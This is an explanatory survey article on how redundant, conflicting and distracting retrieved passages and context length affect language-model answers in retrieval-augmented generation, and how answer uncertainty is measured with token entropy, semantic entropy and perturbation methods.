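# Redundant and conflicting retrieved evidence: effects on a language model's answers under a fixed token budget

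## What are redundant and conflicting evidence, and how is a model's uncertainty measured?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question and places them in a language model's prompt. The model, or generator, then reads the passages and writes the answer. This lets the model use text that is newer or more specialised than its training data, and readers can check the answer against the passages.

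Prompts have limited room, and some retrieved passages repeat each other or support answers that cannot both be right. Experiments on how such passages affect a model's answer have produced mixed results. One difficulty is that a spread of probability over several answers, a change of answer and a wrong answer are different things and must be measured separately.

### From question to prompt

In an invented example, someone asks, "What time does the Hartwell library close on Saturdays?" The collection holds five passages that match the question to some degree.

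| Rank by relevance | Passage | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Events listing on the town's website: the Hartwell library is open on Saturdays, with story time in the morning |
| 2 | B | The same listing in the local newspaper, under a new headline |
| 3 | C | Library page from three years ago: Saturday closing time 6 p.m. |
| 4 | D | Library notice from this spring: Saturday closing time now 5 p.m. |
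| 5 | E | Saturday hours of the swimming pool next door |

*Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pipeline as retrieve, rerank, truncate, then generate. Retrieval is a fast search that returns a set of candidate passages. In reranking, a slower model typically reads the question together with each candidate and scores the candidate's relevance to the question. Truncation cuts off the ranked list at the token budget, a limit that engineers set either in tokens (word fragments, often three or four characters long) or as a number of passages. The remaining passages go into the prompt.

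If each passage is 200 tokens long and the budget is 600, the prompt has room for passages A, B and C but not D and E. The only closing time in the prompt is then 6 p.m., which is wrong. No component has malfunctioned, since A and B match the words of the question better than a terse notice does. But they are distractors, passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer, and B adds nothing to A. The ranking measured relevance, while the person asking needed utility, the amount by which a passage improves the answer.

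Suppose the system prunes the redundant passage B, removing it entirely instead of moving it down the order. D now fits, so the prompt contains both the correct time and the old one, and the generator has to resolve the conflict.

A retriever typically scores each document individually, but the generator receives the documents together (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*). The ranking goes wrong here because overlap and contradiction are properties of the set, which scores for individual passages cannot capture.

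Real budgets are larger than 600 tokens. OpenAI's documentation for its file search tool lists a default of at most 20 chunks (a chunk is a passage of a document stored as one unit), each 800 tokens long, for a maximum of 16,000 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens. In the extreme case where all 20 chunks are consecutive parts of one long document, they contain only 8,400 tokens of distinct text, so almost half the budget is repetition even if no two documents in the collection repeat each other. Developers can lower the number of results, which OpenAI notes can save tokens and time but may reduce answer quality.

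### Copies, paraphrases and shared sources

Redundancy means overlap between passages, and exact copies are the easiest kind to define. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counts two chunks as duplicates only if every byte matches. The measure of redundancy is then the number of retrieved chunks divided by the number of distinct ones. If only five of fifteen chunks are distinct, the ratio is 3, and ten chunks could be removed without losing any content.

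Schelpe, who works for a vendor of deduplication software, traces such copies to several causes:

- encyclopedia pages that other sites mirror, and articles that many outlets syndicate;
- files that enter the index twice under different identifiers;
- hybrid search, in which a keyword search and a meaning-based search can each return the same passage.

How common copies are depends heavily on the collection. Removing them saved 0.16% of the bytes across 22.2 million passages from academic search benchmarks. It saved 24% in a collection of 1,526 passages that Schelpe built from Wikipedia revisions, successive versions of scientific papers and Stack Exchange threads to imitate a company's files. The 24% depends on what Schelpe included, so it is better evidence that large savings are possible than that a typical company would see them.

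A byte-for-byte test would not identify passages A and B as duplicates, because the newspaper changed the headline. A full paraphrase, which keeps the facts but rewrites every sentence, is even harder to detect because a system has to compare meanings. To separate the effect of wording from that of content, Ross and colleagues built three sets of documents around the same answer. The first repeats a single document verbatim. The second contains versions of that document that a language model reworded under instructions to keep all the information and add none. The third contains documents from different genres, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, each of which alone gives a strong model enough information to produce the answer.

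Passages can also overlap in ways that comparing their texts won't reveal. If five newspapers each rewrite the same council press release, and the release has a typing error in the closing time, all five print the wrong time. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes this as a long-standing problem in information fusion, the field that combines reports from several sensors. Reports that share a source of error look like independent confirmation, and adding them up as if they were independent overstates the evidence. A verbatim copy adds no information, while each further noisy report from the same source adds some, but less than the one before.

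Differences in wording, or even in genre, don't prove that documents are independent. Ross and colleagues used documents from FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events. The texts differ a good deal, but nobody observed the events, so the texts can't provide the corroboration that five people would if each had walked to the library door.

*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) makes the usual argument that repetition wastes the token budget because it takes up room in the prompt that complementary evidence could have used. Ross and colleagues reply, in effect, that this assumes there is other evidence to crowd out. When the answer is a single fact and one document contains it, a second copy may displace nothing of value and might even reinforce the right answer.

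### Contradictions, outdated facts, scope and ambiguity

Two passages conflict when they support answers that cannot both be right. Many apparent conflicts do not meet this definition. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 search queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators independently labelled each query by the cause of the disagreement among its results and settled their differences by discussion, and a third reviewed the label.

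Sources contradict each other outright either because one is mistaken or because the matter is in dispute. As an example of a mistake, one page in the dataset gives 4 April 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, while another mistakenly gives 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode. Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes is in dispute, and the retrieved pages support opposite answers.

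An outdated fact was once correct. The search results give 35, 37 and 38 as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, depending on each page's date. Library passages C and D conflict in the same way.

Apparent conflicts caused by differences in scope usually disappear when the sources are read closely. "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" are the same answer to when the Titanic set sail, given at two levels of detail. Two pages that seem to give opposite answers about whether public transport is faster than driving may both be accurate, because the answer can differ between cities.

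Ambiguity lies in the question. For example, "CI" in police usage can mean Confidential Informant or Circle Inspector. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles made clear that each date belonged to a different part of the company's history. A system that shortens passages to save tokens may therefore cut the words that reconcile the dates.

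Each kind of conflict calls for a different answer. Cattan and colleagues hold that a good system should disregard a source that is wrong, report both sides of a live dispute neutrally, prefer the most recent figure when the fact has changed, and combine answers that are compatible. They class 297 of the 458 queries (65%) as conflicting, but that total includes 115 on which the answers are compatible. Under the stricter definition, which excludes these, 182 remain (40%), made up of 115 disputes, 62 outdated facts and 5 cases of misinformation. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary search results conflict, because the team picked queries from datasets that it expected to provoke conflict.

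Current models cannot reliably tell the types of conflict apart. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven specialised classifiers and two general language models on 406 of the same queries. The most accurate system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the type correctly 70% of the time. A program that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

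### Token entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the prompt contains passages C and D and the generator has written "The library closes at". Nearly all the probability for the next token will fall on "5" and "6", and the question is how it divides. Token entropy puts a number on the division:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

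The sum runs over every possible next token v, and p(v) is the probability of that token. With the natural logarithm, H is measured in nats. If "5" has a probability of 0.9 and "6" has 0.1, the two terms are 0.095 and 0.230, and H is 0.33 nats. If each has a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. If one token has a probability of 1, H is zero.

The formula contains no reference to the truth. Put the 0.9 on "6" instead, and the entropy is still 0.33.

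With K options the maximum is ln K, so dividing by ln K gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. For two options, 0.33 nats becomes 0.47 and 0.69 nats becomes 1. Song and colleagues use this form because commercial services often reveal only the K most probable tokens at each step. They rescale those K probabilities to add up to one, calculate the entropy H_t at each step t, and average over the T tokens of a short trial answer:

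U = (1 / (T ln K)) Σ H_t

Both operations affect how to interpret the value. If K is 10 and eight of the ten tokens have almost no probability, the same even split between "5" and "6" scores 0.30 instead of 1, so values are comparable only at the same K. Averaging also dilutes uncertainty that is confined to one token. In an eight-token answer where only the hour is in doubt, an entropy of 0.69 nats on that token becomes a mean of 0.09. There is no agreed remedy. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) got better results from the first token alone with a Llama model, but from all the tokens with two Qwen models.

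Entropy is higher on average when a model's answer is wrong. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and reports a mean entropy of 0.84 nats for correct answers and 1.57 for incorrect ones. *L-RAG* (2026) found a narrower gap in a system that starts from a document summary and fetches more text only when entropy is high. The means there were 1.72 for correct answers and 2.20 for incorrect ones, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, and the distributions overlapped substantially. If both are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to detect a trend across thousands of questions, but it is weak evidence about any single answer.

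These figures also compare different questions. Measuring the effect of a particular passage requires holding the question fixed and comparing the entropy with and without that passage. The natural starting point is the model's prior, its distribution over answers before it receives any passage.

### Entropy over meanings, and consistency under perturbation

Token entropy mixes up doubt about a fact with indecision about phrasing. A generator that splits its probability between "5 p.m." and "five o'clock" has a high entropy at that point and no doubt about the closing time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get round this by measuring the spread over meanings. They sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments, and sort them into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails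 the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group. A second language model judges the entailment. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

When a service does not provide probabilities, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c). Suppose ten samples about the library come out as "5 p.m." four times, "It closes at five" three times and "6 p.m." three times. The entropy is 1.09 nats if each string is counted separately, but it falls to 0.61 nats if the first two are grouped as one meaning, which gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

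Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy scored 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy over token sequences. They ran these tests without passages in the prompt, because with passages the models made too few errors to study. The result therefore concerns gaps in a model's own knowledge and may not carry over to RAG.

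Grouping by meaning has a weakness similar to the Titanic example. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful, although the launch date was not in dispute.

Answer stability, in the broad sense, is how rarely the answer changes when someone adds, removes, repeats or reorders passages, or samples the model again. Sampling again from an identical prompt tests only the last of these. Stability also depends on how the system picks tokens. A model that always picks the most probable token will repeat the same answer whether that token has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, but a small change to the prompt may change the answer in the first case and not in the second.

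Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, turn disturbance of this sort into a measurement. Their method, R2C, is for systems that search several times in the course of working out one answer. The system first runs normally and produces its most likely answer. R2C then reruns it a number of times, and in each rerun it applies one randomly chosen disturbance:

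- Query paraphrasing keeps the reasoning at a randomly chosen step but rewords the search query, which may bring back different documents.
- Critical rethinking has the model treat what it has retrieved so far as unhelpful and write a new query on that assumption.
- Answer validation comes at the end. The model summarises the documents and checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question; if the check fails, it starts a new line of reasoning.

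From there, the system continues as usual to a final answer. Confidence is the share of reruns whose answer matches the original, so eight matches in ten reruns give a confidence of 0.8.

The team tested R2C on five reasoning systems, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. R2C's average AUROC was 82, where 100 is perfect, compared with 57.5 for semantic entropy. The disturbances account for only part of that gap, because rerunning the whole process from scratch and counting matching answers, with no deliberate disturbance, scored 74.

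R2C changes the queries, so it tests the retriever and the generator together. A low score means that the answer depends on the route the search happens to take, but it does not show whether a duplicate, an outdated page or a badly worded query caused it. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one thing in the prompt and keep the rest fixed.

### How certainty, stability, correctness and faithfulness come apart

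Whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages is separate from whether it is true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim faithful if the retrieved passages entail it, and factual if established, verifiable knowledge supports it. An answer that copies an outdated page is therefore faithful even though it is false, and a correct answer that the model recalls from its training is unfaithful if no passage mentions it.

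Researchers disagree about which kind of missing support makes a statement a "hallucination." Some apply the word to anything the passages do not support. Fadeeva and colleagues object that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the search failed to find it. In the narrowest sense, a hallucination is supported by neither the passages nor the facts. When a study uses the word more loosely, readers need to know which kind of support is missing.

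The library example yields most of the combinations.

| Passages in the prompt, and the answer | Low entropy | Stable | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D alone; "5 p.m." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C alone; "6 p.m." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A and B; "5 p.m.", from training data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A and B; "8 p.m." on every run | yes | yes | no | no |
| C and D; "6 p.m." at 0.95 in one order, "5 p.m." at 0.95 in the other | yes | no | depends on the order | to one passage |
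| C and D; an even split, and this run gives "5 p.m." | no | no | yes | to D only |

Language models often give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for every question a model got wrong and labelled the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original answer. In larger models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Semantic entropy distinguished the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. These low scores follow almost by definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and these samples all agree, so the persistence of self-consistent errors in larger models is the more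 informative result.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 there, not much better than guessing.

Those experiments involved no retrieval. In RAG, a retrieved passage can lead the model to a confident error. Hsu and colleagues had two language models judge the top ten passages for about 5,000 questions, and labeled a passage misleading only when both models agreed. Between 20% and 35% of the passages were labeled misleading, depending on the search system. When the generator read one passage at a time, its mean entropy on the first token was 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for all the others. The others include useless passages, which may also leave a model undecided, so the comparison does not establish that misleading passages produce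 more certainty than correct ones. It is still evidence against the idea that high entropy will reveal a misleading passage.

The same team also tried a simple method in which the generator answers from each passage separately and the answer with the lowest entropy is kept. The chosen answer failed to match the reference exactly in 59.6% of cases. Some of those failures will be correct answers in different words. With the team's improved method, 41% of answers matched exactly, but the score was 64% when GPT-4o judged whether the meaning was equivalent. Even with a generous allowance for phrasing, a large share of the most confident answers were wrong.

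Song and colleagues developed Information Gain Pruning, a filtering method that ranks passages by how much each one lowers the generator's entropy. They propose that several relevant passages can together spread the generator's probability over competing answers, making its answer less stable and sometimes less accurate. But each added passage also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might have the same effect without any repetition or conflict.

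## Do more passages hurt when the context length stays the same?

Added passages could worsen an answer because of their content or only because they make the context longer. If length is the cause, removing any text will help, but if the passages interfere with each other, it matters which ones the system removes.

Keeping the number of tokens constant and changing what fills them is a better test than cutting a long prompt and scoring the answers again. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a cut can remove both distractors and text that the answer needs. The change in score then combines a gain and a loss, so it does not settle whether more passages hurt.

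### What length costs by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to lengthen prompts without adding competing information. They split short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into the necessary facts and the question, and put filler between them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

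Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. It fell even when the team masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it but its tokens still took up positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama and a Mistral model lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task. Commercial models generally lost less accuracy with the spaces. GPT-4o, for example, lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems.

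Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking leaves a gap in the positions unlike anything in a model's training. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler (numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time, but only 48% to 54% with the same filler masked.

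Spaces are also a poor substitute for ordinary text. On multiple-choice questions, adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while adding the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%.

Finding a code is easier than solving a problem, so these results don't show how much a longer context hurts reasoning. When the model only has to look up a fact, neutral text seems to do little harm, even at twice the 16,000-token default of OpenAI's file search.

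### Fewer documents in the same number of tokens

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents in the prompt while keeping its length constant. They used MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For example, to give the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, a model has to find out that St. Louis hosted the games, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and what Missouri's average summer temperature is.

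Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, which the team treated as separate documents. Two to four contain the necessary facts, and the rest are distractors on related topics. The team cut the set to 15, 10 and 8 documents, and finally to the supporting ones alone. Each time, they extended the remaining documents with surrounding text from the original articles, so the total length stayed the same. The key facts stayed in similar positions.

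The models tested were a small and a large version each of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion) and Gemma2 (9 and 27 billion). Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With fewer documents, scores rose by 5% to 10% on average for Llama and Gemma, and by less in the small versions. Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents, and slightly higher with 8 or 10. Without any documents, all six models scored 0.05 or less, so they were not answering from memory.

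At a fixed length, four of the six models did worse with more documents. But when Levy and colleagues replaced a distractor with more text from a remaining article, they changed the filler's subject as well as the number of documents. Paragraphs on other Olympics and other states contain plausible wrong answers, and the rest of an article about St. Louis may contain fewer. The researchers suggest that overlapping or conflicting details might also contribute, but they did not vary either one.

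### Random passages

The same team then replaced the retrieved distractors with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. In this version, the large models did better as the number of documents rose. If handling many documents were hard in itself, they should have done worse. The random paragraphs may have helped by replacing text from the supporting articles, which is closer to the question and more likely to mislead.

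In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) found that adding random documents to the right one could raise accuracy, by up to about 35% in some settings. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *The Powerless Noise* and traced much of it to the prompt.

The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one, and the system cut off the output after 15 tokens. Under those conditions, Llama 3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly when given only the right document and 68.7% when given 12 random documents as well. The low score was mostly a formatting failure. The model wrote placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer.

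Mazuryk and colleagues then used a proper chat format, a limit of 100 tokens and simpler instructions. All five models they tested scored between 81% and 87% with the right document alone, and adding 14 random documents lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With another wording of the instructions, Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points from the random documents.

Prompt length was not fixed in these tests, so they don't directly check the MuSiQue result. But they make it less likely that random text itself helps. Random passages seem roughly neutral, and seem to help only when they replace something worse.

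In the reproduction, with the right document next to the question, Llama 2 scored 55.9% when the context also held 10 random documents and 37.1% when it held 10 retrieved distractors instead. All the documents were about 100 words long, so the two contexts were nearly equal in length. Both figures come from the flawed original prompt, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Strong and weak competitors

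Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. Each prompt contained 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which held the answer. In one condition, the other 19 were the passages that ranked highest for the question under BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. The other condition kept 4 of these strong competitors and replaced the other 15 with passages from far down the ranking. The team excluded any distractor that contained the text of the answer.

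The experiment tested two small models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after minor normalisation.

| Snippets in the prompt | Phi-2, exact match | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right snippet alone | 52.5 | 0.704 | 51.5 | 0.683 |
| Right snippet, 19 strong competitors | 24.5 | 0.459 | 22.0 | 0.387 |
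| Right snippet, 4 strong and 15 weak competitors | 30.5 | 0.516 | 26.5 | 0.455 |

For Phi-2, weaker competitors raised exact match by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.0). For Qwen the gain was 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 9.5, so it could be chance. F1 rose by 0.057 for Phi-2 (0.016 to 0.099) and by 0.068 for Qwen (0.015 to 0.122), and both intervals exclude zero. The number of passages was the same and the length was nearly the same, so neither can explain these gains.

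The replacement restored only about a fifth of the exact matches that Phi-2 had lost. The remaining loss can't all be attributed to length, because the prompt still contained four strong competitors.

With 80-word snippets, the effect was much smaller. Qwen's exact match did not improve, and F1 rose by only 0.020. Exact match had little room to recover, since 19 strong competitors had lowered it only from 31.0 to 29.5. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets preserve context that helps a model tell the passages apart. If so, how much competing passages hurt depends partly on how a system divides its documents.

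This experiment varies only how closely the distractors match the question, not duplication or contradiction. Excluding passages that contain the answer also excludes repeated support for it, and the team did not sort the distractors by whether they contradicted the correct passage.

### Larger models and longer documents

Two later studies used larger models. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used 270 questions about long documents such as reports and scientific papers. It added two or four other documents to the one with the answer. The added documents were either on the same topic or taken from the sets for other questions, and all were 10 to 40 pages long. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

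| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 on the same topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 2 from other questions | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 4 on the same topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Source and 4 from other questions | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

For gpt-5-mini, documents on the same topic lower the score by 3 to 4 points more than the others do, and the difference is statistically significant when both prompt sizes are pooled (p = 0.016). Gemini shows no consistent difference, and Grok shows one only with four added documents.

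Prompts with same-topic documents were also longer, by about 11% at the median with two added documents and 6% with four. But adding four documents from other questions roughly tripled the prompt's length and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by only 1.5 points, so a 6–11% difference in length is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, gave models 300 short records, totaling about 20,000 tokens, and asked for a fact from one of them. When the other records were unrelated filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 always answered correctly. When the others had the same format but described different entities, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1, although only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Records about entities with the same surname as the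 target did little harm, with Claude scoring 100% and GPT-4.1 98.3%. At least in this artificial task, a similar layout therefore did more harm than a similar name.

### A few competitors can do much of the damage

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of strong competitors in prompts of a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell steeply as the share rose from zero to 10%, and much more slowly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, 58% of the total loss occurred between zero and 10%. This may be why weakening 15 of 19 competitors restored so little in the SQuAD experiment, where strong competitors still made up 21% of the distractors.

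The same team shortened prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 by removing only strong competitors or only random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whichever kind they removed. Removing strong competitors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none were left.

Accuracy improved even when the team removed only random passages and the amount of strongly competing text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. This is good evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, at least for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters reading very long prompts that already contain many competing passages. Few RAG systems fill a token budget that large, so the choice of passages probably matters more than length in ordinary prompts.

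### Does attention explain the loss?

The most common explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. When the model is about to write a token, it gives each of the n tokens in the prompt a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_l)

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *BEE-RAG* that these weights spread out as a system adds documents, which leaves less attention for the important ones. They measure the spread with the same formula as token entropy, but apply it to the weights on the input instead of the probabilities for the next token, so a model can spread its attention widely and still be certain of its answer.

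Wang and colleagues found that attention entropy rose when they increased the number of documents from 3 to 30. To explain the rise, they assume that attention scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Entropy is then approximately ln n − ½ for a prompt of length n, so a prompt ten times as long should add 2.3 nats. The measured rise was less than half that, which suggests that real attention is more selective than it would be under this assumption.

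Under this assumption, entropy depends only on the number of tokens, so the account predicts no change when documents are added at a fixed context length, as they were in the MuSiQue experiment. It can explain competition only if some passages receive higher scores than others.

Gao and colleagues measured scores in the attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to finding the right passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens in strong competitors scored on average 5.83 higher than tokens in a repeated filler sentence. Since e^5.83 is about 340, each competitor token receives about 340 times as much attention weight as a filler token. If strong competitors make up 10% of the distracting text, they receive 34 / (34 + 0.9), or 97%, of the attention given to distractors. This would explain why the first few strong competitors do so much harm.

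The formula fits the team's own shortening experiment less well. If nearly all the attention lost to distractors goes to strong competitors, removing random passages should barely help. But for most of the range, it helped about as much as removing strong competitors. Random passages may attract more attention than the repeated sentence does, which would reduce the discrepancy.

None of this shows that the spread of attention causes the errors. The best test is to change the attention without changing the text, and *BEE-RAG* comes close. It has the model judge how useful each document is, then uses that judgment to set a bonus added to the attention scores of the document's tokens. The bonuses are scaled so that attention entropy should stay steady as the prompt grows. With this method, average exact match across four question-answering datasets rose from 28.7 to 31.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B and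 from 26.4 to 30.2 for LLaMA-3-8B.

But the bonuses also direct attention to the documents the model considers useful, which could help even if a wide spread were harmless. Removing the control on the bonuses' variance lowered Qwen's average to 26.9, below that of the ordinary system. This result does not separate the two effects, because the variance also determines how much the model's judgements count.

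The derivation also contains a small error. The published expression for entropy depends on the average bonus, but adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so it shouldn't change the entropy. Under the same assumptions, the result should be ln n − ½ − σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the bonuses. The practical conclusion still holds, because longer prompts still need a larger variance.

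Gao and colleagues tried a more direct change, dividing all attention scores by 0.9 to concentrate the weights on the highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy fell at every share of strong competitors. They explain that the model had learned to work with unmodified scores, so the change disrupted it in other ways. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the causal claim.

For each prompt, Liu measured how far the log-probability of the correct code fell relative to a short prompt, and compared this drop with the model's attention to the right sentence. Attention to that sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop, depending on the model, while prompt length accounted for 2% to 8%.

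Most of the loss, however, came from prompts where another sentence gave a different code for the same thing. Nothing marked either code as correct, so even an ideal reader would have had to guess. Attention might well divide between two such sentences even if this didn't cause the error. In prompts without a contradiction, where losses were small, attention accounted for only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

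*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies individual attention heads that follow irrelevant text. As the irrelevant text grew from 1 token to 300, attention to it rose and the model's score for the correct answer fell, but both effects levelled off at about 50 tokens. Beyond that, more text made the model more likely to repeat it but did not lower the correct answer's score further. This pattern is easier to explain by the content of the added text than by a steady dilution of attention with length.

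## What does repeating the same evidence do to an answer?

The distractors in the previous experiments drew models towards other answers, whereas a repeated passage supports the same answer again. The effect of repetition therefore depends largely on whether the model's prior or another part of the prompt supports a different answer.

### When the answer has no rival

Ross and colleagues tested repetition with prompts in which every document supported the same answer. Their questions were about invented events, so the models had almost nothing to recall and were right at most 4% of the time without documents. Four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered 1,900 questions using one to five documents.

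Llama-3.1-8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five identical copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, it was right 87.8% of the time. Copies made little difference to the other models too. The smallest scored about 3.5 points higher with two or three copies than with one, but lost that gain with more. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.3 points lower with five copies than with one.

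When the fact is undisputed, a copy therefore does harm mainly by taking up space. In this test, a system with room for five passages would lose nearly 16 points by filling it with copies of one document.

It is less clear why variety helps. A set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry, which was the easiest genre to answer from. On a wider set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6% with an encyclopedia entry alone and 61.9% with a social media post alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from including one clear document rather than from several documents agreeing. Ross and colleagues found that variety still helped when no document contained the wording of the answer (the score rose from 41.7% to 64.7% on 252 such questions), but even then one document could be clearer than another.

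### Paraphrases against the model's prior

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested repeated evidence against the answer a model gives without documents. The GroupQA dataset contains contested yes/no questions that GPT-4o wrote on 95 topics, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept the paragraph from each page that best matched the question. Language models then labelled which side each document supported. Naphade kept only the questions with at least one document on each side, which left 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents.

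The main experiment used 200 of these questions, chosen at random. The model first answered from its prior knowledge. Naphade then added up to ten documents that all opposed this answer, and recorded whether the answer flipped and how many documents it took. The documents came from different web pages in one condition and were paraphrases of a single page in the other.

| Model | Answers flipped by distinct documents | Mean number needed | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Mean number needed |
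|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

In all four models, paraphrases of one document flipped more answers than distinct documents did, even though distinct documents contain more information. When distinct documents did flip an answer, it took fewer of them. With Llama, distinct documents flipped more answers when the prompt held only one or two documents, but paraphrases flipped more when it held a larger number.

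Variety can't fully explain the early lead of the distinct documents, because a single document has no variety. Rewording may weaken a text slightly. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.9% with one paraphrase and 72.6% with the original. The averages in the table also cover only the questions whose answers flipped. If the additional answers that paraphrases flipped were harder to flip, they would raise the average number needed.

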